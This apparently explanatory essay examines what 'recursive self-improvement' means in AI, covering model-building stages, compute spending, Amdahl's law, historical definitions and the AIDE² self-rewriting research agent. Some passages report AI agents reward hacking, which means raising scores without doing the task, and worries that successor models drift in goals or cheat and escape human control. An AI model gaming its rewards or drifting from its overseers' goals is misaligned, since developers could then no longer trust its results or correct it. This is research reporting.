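# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what the term means, and why it is confused with the transformation of society

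## How AI models are built, and two separate questions about their progress

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Some companies apply the term to any contribution AI makes to improving a model, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job alone, as the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reported in September 2026. Many people also take it to imply a rapid upheaval in the economy and daily life. Whether self-improvement would cause such an upheaval depends largely on what building a model involves, because that is the work AI would speed up.

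### From an idea to a released model

A large AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training means adjusting the weights repeatedly to improve the network's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, divides the making of a model into stages that run from gathering data to monitoring the finished product. Research takes place before and between those stages. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks this research down into having ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The steps follow a rough order, though in practice they overlap and teams go back and forth.

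Someone has to choose which ideas to test. A team might suspect that a different network design would learn more from the same text, or that a model would reason better if it practised on harder problems. There are always more ideas than machines to test them on, so a good part of a researcher's skill is guessing which ones deserve a trial. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark named this sort of taste and judgment as an area where people still had an advantage over the models.

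Developers then collect text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and filter out what they do not want the model to learn. A growing share of the data is synthetic, meaning that a program, often an earlier AI model, generated it. Engineers also write the code that feeds the data to the network, spreads the work over thousands of chips and recovers when some fail. Anthropic's model, Claude, now writes most of that company's code.

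Before committing to a large model, researchers train small ones. They change one thing, compare the results and check whether any improvement holds as the model grows, since a change that helps a small network may do nothing for a large one. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, developers often call these trials "derisking runs". Researchers get new ideas from the results, and a team may repeat this process many times before the main run begins.

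The main training run, or pre-training, exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not particularly good at being useful.

Post-training makes the model skilled at tasks. Developers fine-tune the base model on chosen examples, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The rewards are sometimes based on human preferences, but for mathematics and code a program can often judge the output by checking the answer or running tests. These checks cost little and can be run millions of times, which helps explain why models have made much of their recent progress on such problems.

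Developers test the model throughout, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, a model gets a real codebase and a real bug report, and has to write a repair that passes the project's own tests. Favaro and Clark recount that models went from low single-digit scores to saturating it, or scoring close to the maximum, within two years. Developers can no longer use a saturated benchmark to tell a good model from a better one. Systems also often do better on tests than in real work, where the tasks are messier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evaluation gap. A rising score is therefore evidence of rising capability, but weaker evidence of how useful the model will be in a job such as accounting.

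A trained model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. To let it act, engineers add a scaffold, which is software that sends the model's commands to a computer or web browser, returns the results and stores notes for the next step. A model whose scaffold lets it pursue a goal over many steps is called an agent. A better scaffold can make the same trained model more capable, so AI can progress without new training.

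The last step is release, though not every system is released. A company can open the system to the public, sell access to it or keep it for its own staff. After a release, the company monitors how the system performs and makes smaller updates. By then, work on the successor is usually well under way.

### Where the computing power goes

AI developers call computing power "compute". Training compute is used for the main training run and for post-training, and experimental compute is used for the trials that come before. A finished model uses inference compute each time someone runs it, whether that person is a customer or a researcher with a team of agents. These categories overlap. In reinforcement learning, the model must produce many attempts before they can be rewarded, so a large part of that training consists of inference. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate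 steps before they answer, have also raised the amount of compute a single question can use.

Final training runs appear to be a minority of the cost of developing AI models, though outsiders tend to picture them as the bulk of it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that they took about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024, or 9.6 per cent. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Three companies are a small sample, and the error bars are wide. The figures also measure dollars, not calculations, and the two differ because experiments leave chips idle more often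 than final runs do. But final runs were a minority of the spending at all three companies, despite their very different sizes. Spending has grown a great deal since then, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at roughly $50 billion, for compute of every kind.

This matters for self-improvement because an agent may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run, and it needs chips that another experiment could have used. Favaro and Clark make the same point about their own company, where carrying out research now takes almost no human time but still requires compute.

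Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled, and a company can do twice as much with the chips it already owns. Epoch AI gives the example of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GRPO compares several answers to the same question with one another, so it doesn't need a second network to estimate how good each answer should be. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a less clear-cut case. Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. Some of GPT-5's improvement came from reasoning for longer when in use, so part of the compute saved in training was used for inference instead.

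Efficiency is the part of progress that AI researchers, human or artificial, can most directly improve by thinking. But they still need compute to test each idea at a reasonable scale.

### Are models improving faster, and is society changing faster?

Suppose that a company used to need twelve months to get from one model to the next, and now needs six. Suppose also that the new model is as large an advance as a twelve-month step used to bring. (Without that condition the example would prove little, since a company can halve the interval by releasing improvements half the size.)

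On the day the new model is ready, the company has a capability it would otherwise have had half a year later. The model scores higher on benchmarks, and the company's researchers can put it to work on the next one. If the company sells access, programmers around the world can start using the model the same day.

On that same day, a hospital has the same staff, beds and records system as the day before. Any AI tools its doctors have still run on an older model, which the hospital's lawyers and technicians took months to approve, and a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years still takes two years. The local court has the same judges, backlog and appeal deadlines. A factory's machines run at the same speed as before, and redesigning its production line would need new equipment, which the supplier expects to deliver in the spring.

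Capability is what an AI system can do when somebody uses it. Deployment is making the system available for use, inside or outside the developer's company. Diffusion is the spread of the technology into what people, firms and institutions do. In the example, capability has jumped and deployment may follow within hours, but diffusion has not begun.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic and reported on it in November 2026. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. That is close to the halving in the example. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between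 July and October. The company's staff had the benefit of its internal models, but hospitals and courts could not use those three.

The AI policy researcher Séb Krier opens his May 2026 essay, *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by separating two questions. The first is whether models, along with their scaffolds, are improving faster. The second is whether society is changing faster. Krier thinks the wider effect on society and the economy depends mostly on deployment, adoption and other bottlenecks.

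The two questions call for different evidence. The evidence for the first is how long it takes to achieve a given increase in capability, which Krier expects to fall. The evidence for the second is what hospitals, courts and factories do, along with output, employment and who holds power. Answering yes to either question does not settle the other. Favaro and Clark, whose employer has an interest in stressing the importance of its models, write that recursive self-improvement alone does not suggest an immediate change in industrial production, how societies are organised or how markets work. They also expect major changes in the world even if models stopped improving today, because so many people and firms have yet to use the existing ones.

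There are reasons to expect AI research to speed up before most other work does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) observes that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also have unmatched data on how they do this research. By contrast, a judge's work has few clear measures of success, and much of a nurse's work is not digital.

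### Amdahl's law

Both questions run into the same piece of arithmetic, which comes from computer design. Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. Let p be the share of the original time that this part took, and s the number of times faster it becomes. The whole job then goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster.

If AI makes 95 per cent of a 100-hour job ten times faster, those 95 hours shrink to 9.5. The other 5 hours don't change, so the job now takes 14.5 hours, which is about 6.9 times faster overall. If the fast part became a hundred times faster, the job would take 5.95 hours, a speed-up of almost 17 times. Even if the fast part took no time at all, the 5 slow hours would remain, so the job can never become more than 20 times faster. As the fast part shrinks, the slow part takes up a larger share of the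 total time, rising from 5 per cent of the original job to more than a third of the 14.5-hour version.

Anthropic has encountered this in practice. Favaro and Clark report that once Claude was producing more code, human review became a new bottleneck. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) quote a later figure from the company that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time idle, waiting for human input. When they wrote, people still set the higher-level directions of research and made the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop, such as whether to begin a costly training run.

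Those last human steps are tempting to hand over to AI. In the 100-hour job, if AI took over half of the remaining 5 hours and also did that half instantly, the maximum speed-up would rise from 20 times to 40. Pistillo and colleagues argue that each further step of automation therefore speeds up the work more than the one before, and that a company in a race gives up more and more by holding back.

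The number 20 is only a rough guide, though, because Amdahl's law in this form assumes a fixed list of tasks done one after another by people or machines. Organisations can instead run steps side by side, or find a method that doesn't need the slow one. Krier, who thinks most bottlenecks are hard to remove, grants that AI might avoid them by inventing new ways of producing things, but adds that adopting new methods takes time too. New slow steps can also appear. Chan and colleagues suggest that as AI does more of the research, people's work may shift towards checking that the experiments were sound.

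The law also implies that when the company went from twelve months to six, some of its work may have sped up more than twofold. Suppose three of the original twelve months went on a main training run that nobody could shorten. The company then had to fit the other nine months of work into three, so that work went three times as fast while the whole process went twice as fast. If AI did all of that other work instantly, the interval would still be three months until somebody found a way to train the model with less compute or bought more chips.

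## What the "self" in self-improvement refers to

When a company's old model helps to build its new one, the old model doesn't change, so it isn't obvious what has improved itself. It could be the line of models, the company or the research process. People don't all mean the same thing by "recursive self-improvement", partly because the phrase developed to describe a kind of machine that nobody has built.

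"Recursive" is easier to define than "self-improvement". A recursive process takes its own output as its next input. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, gives the example of tracing someone's ancestors by finding their parents, then their parents' parents, and so on. Recursive self-improvement goes in the other direction, from an AI to its better "child", then to that child's own "child", and so on.

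### From Good's machine to Yudkowsky's seed

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later authors often date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

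1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is better at it than the people who built it.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine can do the same, and so can its successors, which leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

The third step relies on people having built the first machine, since a better designer should be able to build a better one. The fourth step also assumes that the process can repeat, which Good left implicit, as Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research organisation Forethought. The process might not repeat for long. J. S. Hall points out that even if people could create an artificial mind equal to their own, and that mind could create another equal, it wouldn't follow that either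 could improve without limit. Whether the gains grow or fade depends on how much harder each one is to find than the last.

Nothing in Good's argument improves itself. The first machine designs the second and could then sit in a corner, unchanged.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", coined the term "seed AI" for a different kind of machine, which he discusses in a section of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum he founded, defines it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code, without human help. It might start with very little intelligence and reach the human level only after many rounds, whereas Good's process doesn't begin until a machine has surpassed people.

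In a mailing list message, *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky also distinguished weak self-improvement from strong. In the weak sense, an outside process does the improving and doesn't become more powerful itself. A pupil with a good teacher improves in this sense, as long as the teacher stays the same. In the strong sense, the process that does the improving also improves.

A December 2008 post by Yudkowsky gives the fullest account. People can learn new facts and methods, but their brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago, because nobody can redesign their own brain. An AI that understood its own code could redesign itself. If it found a faster way to search its memory, it could install the change and use the faster memory to look for the next improvement. According to a summary of the post, Yudkowsky expected such a process either to stall or to explode, and thought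 that progress at anything like a human pace was very unlikely.

All of this depends on the AI understanding how it works. Yudkowsky granted at the time that an AI without this understanding would find it harder to rewrite itself, and that human programmers would probably have to push its development along. LessWrong's *Recursive self improvement* gives a similar warning about systems that weren't designed for the purpose, such as neural networks, which include today's leading AI systems.

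### Proving a change, and getting better at finding the next one

A program that can rewrite itself can also break itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed a theoretical design in 2003 that avoids this, and named it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel. One part of the machine works on its current task while another part searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its environment, its own initial code and its goal, which might be to collect as much reward as possible over the rest of its life. Before the machine adopts a piece of new code, it must prove that

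expected reward from switching now > expected reward from keeping the old code and searching on.

The right-hand side includes any better code the machine might find later, so a small improvement that would get in the way of a larger one later would fail the test. The new code can replace any part of the old, including the part that searches for proofs.

A Gödel machine, which nobody has fully built, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove, so the machine may have to pass up changes that would help. In practice it would pass up nearly all of them, because such proofs are impractical for complicated programs.

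Even a proven improvement may not make a system any better at finding the next one. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses this point to distinguish three ways a program can change itself. Self-modification changes a program's code without making the program better, as when a computer virus disguises itself to escape detection. Self-improvement raises performance but keeps the same basic method. Genetic algorithms, which try many variants and keep the fittest, are an example. Their gains tend to be large at first and then stop. Recursive self-improvement requires a program to get better at improving itself. Such a program might replace its entire method several times.

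Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster. If you apply it to its own source code, it might become 20 per cent faster on the first pass and 3 per cent faster on the second, and it soon stops improving. There is a loop, because each pass starts from the result of the last, but the faster program still uses the same methods to speed up code. Yampolskiy excludes buying more memory for a similar reason, though inventing a faster type of memory would count.

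Yampolskiy also questioned the word "self". If each generation replaces most of its source code, the code can't be what makes it the same program. He suggests that such a system is really trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. This is close to Good's series of machines, except that each machine must have the same goals as the one before it. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that did this.

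### What present systems improve

Researchers now apply the word "self" to a wide range of methods. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them along two axes. The first axis is what the system improves. They counted 393 papers on improvement while a system is in use, 340 on improvement through training, 318 on improving the evaluators used to judge progress, and 139 on automating research itself. The other 60 deal with theory, limits and safety.

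At its most modest, self-improvement means a model improving an answer by drafting, criticising and revising it. The model's weights don't change, so the benefit is lost when the conversation ends. Revision also doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues cite an influential earlier finding that language models mostly couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less to fix the draft's errors.

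Changes to a scaffold, which Chen and colleagues call a harness, last longer. An agent can rewrite its instructions or save a useful routine and still have them next week. Because both people and agents can read a scaffold, it is the most natural part of itself for an agent to rewrite.

The weights are harder to change deliberately, but a model can generate examples or rewards for its own training. It can also help train a different model. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes A-Evolve-Training, an AI system tasked with improving a language model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques, used the results to choose its next experiments, and modestly raised the model's benchmark performance. In this case, one AI improved another, as in Good's argument. The same is true when a model helps build its successor. When AI improves the research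 process, the gains build up across many systems, none of which needs to improve itself.

The survey's second axis is who checks the improvement. A person may review every change, a program may produce the scores while people audit the results and decide what to deploy, or the system may do all of the checking and apply its own changes. Nearly all the papers concern what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external standard, usually with people auditing the results. They contrast this with open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard. Zittrain raises the same possibility, suggesting that if each AI can also refine the definition of "better", its descendants a few generations later might be quite different from it.

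The counts cover published research and are a poor guide to what happens inside AI companies, which choose what to publish. They are also approximate, because Chen and colleagues sampled papers using capped searches, only one person checked the automatic classification, and about one in seven of the 379 papers they added in a second round was only loosely relevant.

### A research agent that rewrites its own code

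A more practical system than the Gödel machine can run a test instead of requiring a proof. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, AIDE², from the company Weco AI, which has two loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a measurable goal, such as training a more accurate model. It tries changes until it has used up a fixed budget, then submits one solution. A program scores the solution on data the agent never saw, and the agent's grade is its average score across all the tasks. In the outer loop, another agent reads the grades of earlier versions of the research agent and rewrites the code of the best one so far. The new version attempts the same tasks with the same budget. If it beats the highest grade so far, the next round edits this version.

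Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which took two years of human work, scored 0.749. In two further complete runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

A good engineer might have made some of the changes. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final version maintains several approaches and regularly tries a new strategy on the best solution, in case the old one has stalled. It also shows the model a short summary of recent attempts instead of the full history, which made the typical prompt about 7 times shorter on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. Another change, a rule against picking solutions that scored high by luck, never altered the agent's choice in any of the held-out runs that the researchers replayed.

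The gains carried over to tasks that were not used to choose the rewrites. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on four other benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, which the original tasks did not cover. On a separate set of programming tasks, it also did less reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Its rate was 32 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the original agent and 39 per cent for the production agent. This is good evidence that an automatic loop can find general improvements to a scaffold.

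But a lot stayed fixed. The research agents ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash throughout and the rewriting agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and neither model's weights changed. The tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting a rewrite didn't change either. Most importantly, Weco's production agent did all the rewriting in the eight-day run, and it stayed the same. The improved agents worked only on their test tasks, so by Yudkowsky's mailing-list definition this was weak self-improvement. The improvements also didn't come any faster as the run went on, with gaps of 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 attempts between accepted rewrites.

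Srikanth and colleagues tried the missing step in what they call an ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the production agent, giving each three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The improved agent got near its final grade after roughly 20 steps, while the production agent took 40. That difference would matter a great deal if it held up, but the researchers considered the result inconclusive with three runs each, and more runs would have cost too much. So AIDE² improves itself in Yampolskiy's sense, but it is not yet known whether it gets better at improving itself. Srikanth and colleagues use a weaker requirement when they call the system recursive, which is that each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits.

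### Does a system have to understand itself?

An agent in AIDE² can read the scaffold it is rewriting, but it can't read the model inside the scaffold in the same way. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Simon Lermen argues on this basis that automated AI research isn't recursive self-improvement as Yudkowsky meant it in 2008, when he compared it to "rewriting your own source code in RAM". Lermen's point is that today's models have no special insight into how they work. A model might find that its working memory is too small for research, but it would have to work out how to enlarge it by trial and error, much as human researchers do.

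Lermen thinks this affects how quickly AI would improve. An AI that could edit itself directly would get quick feedback and very likely take off fast. Automated research has slower feedback and could go off course, for instance if a new generation learned to cheat on training tasks that its less capable predecessors had built. He still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially.

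The other difference concerns goals. An AI that understood how its own preferences were encoded might be able to preserve them through a rewrite. An AI that trains a successor, like its human developers, can't be sure what goals the new model will end up with, and the goals might drift further with every generation. Lermen expects people to lose control by default either way, with disastrous results.

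A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, separates an "easy" kind from a "hard" one along similar lines. In the easy kind, GPT-5 would train GPT-6 from scratch. In the hard kind, which might be impossible with neural networks, GPT-5 would change its own architecture while keeping all its memories and goals. The post adds that the hard kind carries no danger of misaligned goals because there is no successor, but this is true only because the post defines the hard kind as one in which the goals survive. It doesn't explain how an AI could make sure that they had. One commenter asked how creating a new version of yourself differs from creating a successor, which is Yampolskiy's puzzle again.

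Lermen is right about what Yudkowsky meant, but the objection is weaker as a claim about the original idea, because Good's argument required machines only to design better machines, not to understand themselves. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the process in much the same way. It is enough that AI speeds up AI research and that the progress makes it possible to run faster, better or more numerous AI systems, which speed up research again. An AI that prepares better training data for the next generation already contributes. On this view, "self" describes a process whose output becomes one of its inputs, and no single system has to persist or understand itself.

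In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) worries that a self-improvement loop can run without making progress. Salvaggio says that what counts as the "self" depends on where you draw the boundary around the system. Something has to produce the signal that determines what the system improves, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. Today's agents are many copies of the same trained model. Salvaggio argues that, left to themselves, they may lack the variety a productive loop needs and behave like a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker.

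Salvaggio's main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI models the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the human researchers then graded the models' work. The models coped with the engineering but failed badly at the rest, and they kept going with approaches that were clearly not working. This is evidence against those models being able to run the whole process alone, but not against a loop in which people do some of the work. AIDE², for example, kept finding improvements for most of its eight days after people had chosen the tasks and set up the hidden tests that determined which rewrites it kept.

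Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, would include even more in the "self." He told Live Science that a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

Which boundary makes sense depends on what you want to know. If you want to know whether an AI's goals will survive, the relevant "self" is the individual model, and Lermen's point matters that nobody, including the model, can read those goals off its weights. If you want to know how fast AI will progress, it is the whole research process, including its chips and its people. But a self that large has been improving for decades, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Yampolskiy calls this sort of partnership "indirect" recursive improvement, and denies that it is really self-improvement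 while the people stay the same. People are still much the same today, although they do less of the work.

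## How much of the work AI must do for the term to apply

OpenAI sees "early signs of recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in today's systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI did not yet know how to "safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". Both statements can be true because "full" RSI requires an AI to do much more than the kind OpenAI already sees signs of.

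In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that everyone uses the term to mean that what models can do feeds back into improving models. People disagree about how strong the feedback has to be and how much of the work humans may still do. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes 28 publications, from Good's paper to Anthropic's essay. Most of the terms in the collection appear once and never caught on. Only five of the publications are included for their use of "recursive self-improvement", and they disagree about what it means.

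People use the one name for at least four thresholds. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give each its own definition:

- Feedback: what a system produces today goes back into it tomorrow. For AI, this means that AI contributes to its own improvement.
- Automatability: AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost.
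- Self-sustaining acceleration: AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up, without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.
- Intelligence explosion: AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid using "RSI" as a technical term, because people so often confuse these ideas with one another.

### Any contribution at all

METR's note puts Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Elon Musk among those who count any feedback as recursive self-improvement. Musk said of xAI's Grok models in March 2026 that "every successive model is built by the one before it", but added that the process was not yet fully automated. Someone who reserves the term for full automation would say that recursive self-improvement at xAI hadn't started.

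Under the loose definition, recursive self-improvement began long ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next one. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that the use of AI in AI research looks to some people like the beginning of Good's loop and to others like ordinary tool use. The two groups could agree on everything the models do and still disagree about whether to call it recursive self-improvement.

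Almost any technology would meet a threshold this low. Cunningham and colleagues point out that nearly every technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement. A blacksmith, for example, uses a hammer to make a better hammer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets a slightly higher threshold, requiring that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. AI can do a larger share of the work without meeting this requirement. If a model wrote a program that drew a company's charts ten times faster, AI would have done more of the work, but the next model might be no better for it.

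Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, also uses the term broadly. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he argues that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible. This would be a contradiction if the term meant an explosion. In his paper for Forethought, Ord starts from the fact that people increasingly use AI in AI research, then asks under what conditions this loop would produce an explosion. Genewein and colleagues also define the term broadly, and they treat fully autonomous improvement across a wide range of capabilities as the case most likely to be explosive.

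Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sets a somewhat higher threshold. In *Import AI 460*, Clark (2026) distinguishes a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement from a "prosaic" one, which is "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves". Clark thinks the prosaic version has started at Anthropic, mainly because the company's staff now merge about eight times as much code as they did before 2025, and calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. Even calling it suggestive may overstate the evidence, because a speed-up compounds only if each gain helps produce the next, and a large rise in the amount of code could be a one-time increase.

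### An AI that could build its successor

In Clark's maximalist version, an AI is "smart enough to autonomously design its own successor". Clark puts the chance of this by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Favaro and Clark defined recursive self-improvement similarly in their essay for Anthropic, as "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and added that "we are not there yet".

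A month earlier, in May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported that Anthropic was seeing signs of AI helping speed up AI research, and described this as "a process known as recursive self-improvement". Within five weeks, someone following news about the company could have read that there were early signs of recursive self-improvement, that it hadn't arrived, and that a prosaic form of it had already started.

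Writers who use the term loosely need an adjective when they mean the stronger kind. Yudkowsky wrote of "true" recursive self-improvement in 2007. OpenAI writes "full", as do Favaro and Clark later in their essay, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses "autonomous". "Autonomous" still allows limited human direction, as long as the writer specifies how much people do and where. When an article uses no adjective, it's worth checking which kind the writer means.

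Favaro and Clark's definition depends on the word "capable", because a system may be capable of work that its developers don't give it. This is the difference between automatability and automation. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies could still employ human researchers after AI could replace them, either because new ways of working spread slowly or because of regulation. Suppose a law requires a named engineer to approve every large training run. The company's AI might judge training runs better than the engineer does, at the same cost, but no large run could start until the engineer approved it.

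A company could also automate its research too early, for example if it ran short of money and replaced its researchers with an AI that did worse work. The research would then be automated but not automatable by this definition, because the AI wouldn't be as good as the people were.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra splits the handover of work to AI into three milestones in *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (April 2026), which Cunningham quotes. They are based on a thought experiment in which a sector loses either all its people or all its AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year with people and AI together, and would make 20 with people alone.

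At first, the AI alone would make no progress, so the laboratory would stop without its people. The laboratory reaches adequacy when the AI alone can make any progress, even 1 unit a year. It reaches parity when the AI alone could make more than the 20 units the people could make alone, because losing the AI would then slow the work more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when the AI alone could make more than the 100 units that the people and the AI make together, so that removing the people would speed up the work. The gap between parity and supremacy can be large. A laboratory whose AI could make 60 units alone has passed parity, but it would lose 40 units a year by removing its people.

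Cotra applies the milestones to both AI research and AI production, for six milestones in all. AI production means making the chips, factories, power stations and everything else that AI runs on. In April 2026, Cotra thought AI research was already very close to adequacy.

The milestones show that the other definitions are incomplete. Favaro and Clark don't say how quickly or cheaply the AI has to build its successor. Read literally, their definition could require only adequacy, so an AI that took ten years to produce a slightly better model would qualify. Automatability sets a standard of quality and cost, but its definition doesn't specify whether the human researchers in the comparison have AI tools. In the invented laboratory, the AI has to match 20 units if the researchers work without AI tools and 100 if they work with them.

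Some forecasters have set much more demanding standards, and have sometimes used the same name for different ones. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson coined the term ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") for AI that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. In another paper that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden defined ASARA as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This amounts to 900 hours of research thinking for every hour the person worked. An AI that could do each researcher's job at the researcher's own pace would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second.

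### Faster progress, and progress without limit

The definitions so far depend mainly on who does the work, rather than how quickly the models improve. According to METR, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses speed as the test, reserving the term for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth.

If capability doubles every 12 months on some scale, it grows exponentially. In super-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

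AI progress could accelerate without AI doing much of the work. A company might double its AI's capability at ever shorter intervals because it was buying more chips and hiring more people, but the intervals would stop shrinking when the money ran out. Self-sustaining acceleration, by definition, would continue with the same chips and the same number of staff, so every researcher could still be at work while it happened. Whether it occurs depends on how much each improvement helps in finding the next.

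An intelligence explosion, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, requires a further step. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, the intervals are 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on. The total stays below 48 months however many intervals are added, so the formula fits infinitely many doublings into four years.

If the nth doubling takes 12/n months, the intervals are 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on. They shrink faster at first, but their sum has no upper limit, so capability is finite on every date. In 2019, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones called finite but ever-faster growth a "Type I" explosion and infinite output in finite time a "Type II" explosion. Ord argues in the Forethought paper that recent work has neglected growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

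No real machine can be infinitely capable, so a curve that reaches infinity on some date must stop describing the world before then. Other writers use "explosion" for something that could happen. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill described a "software intelligence explosion" as several years of AI progress squeezed into one through better software alone. Progress could be this fast for a year and then slow down.

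Cunningham and colleagues point out that Good infers an explosion directly from automation, but that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or a bottleneck slows the loop.

A newer definition makes a similar jump, at least in its wording. Tom Davidson and three economists write in a 2026 paper that recursive self-improvement "creates a feedback loop leading to an 'intelligence explosion' and rapid economic growth". If that were part of the meaning, recursive self-improvement would lead to rapid economic growth by definition. Yet they also examine whether it does, and conclude that growth becomes explosive only if the feedback loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

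### Scales for the ground in between

Two publications from autumn 2026 try to classify the systems between a useful assistant and an AI that builds its successor alone. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September paper by Duan and colleagues in China, ranks systems on five levels. People lead most of the work at the lower levels, and systems at higher levels are better at finding their own weaknesses and deciding how to fix them.

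Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) apply the scale to their own work on robots in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*. In their account, the first three levels cover carrying out improvements, choosing a strategy for them and acquiring the experience to learn from. At the fifth level, the system improves the process of improvement. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the levels describe a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

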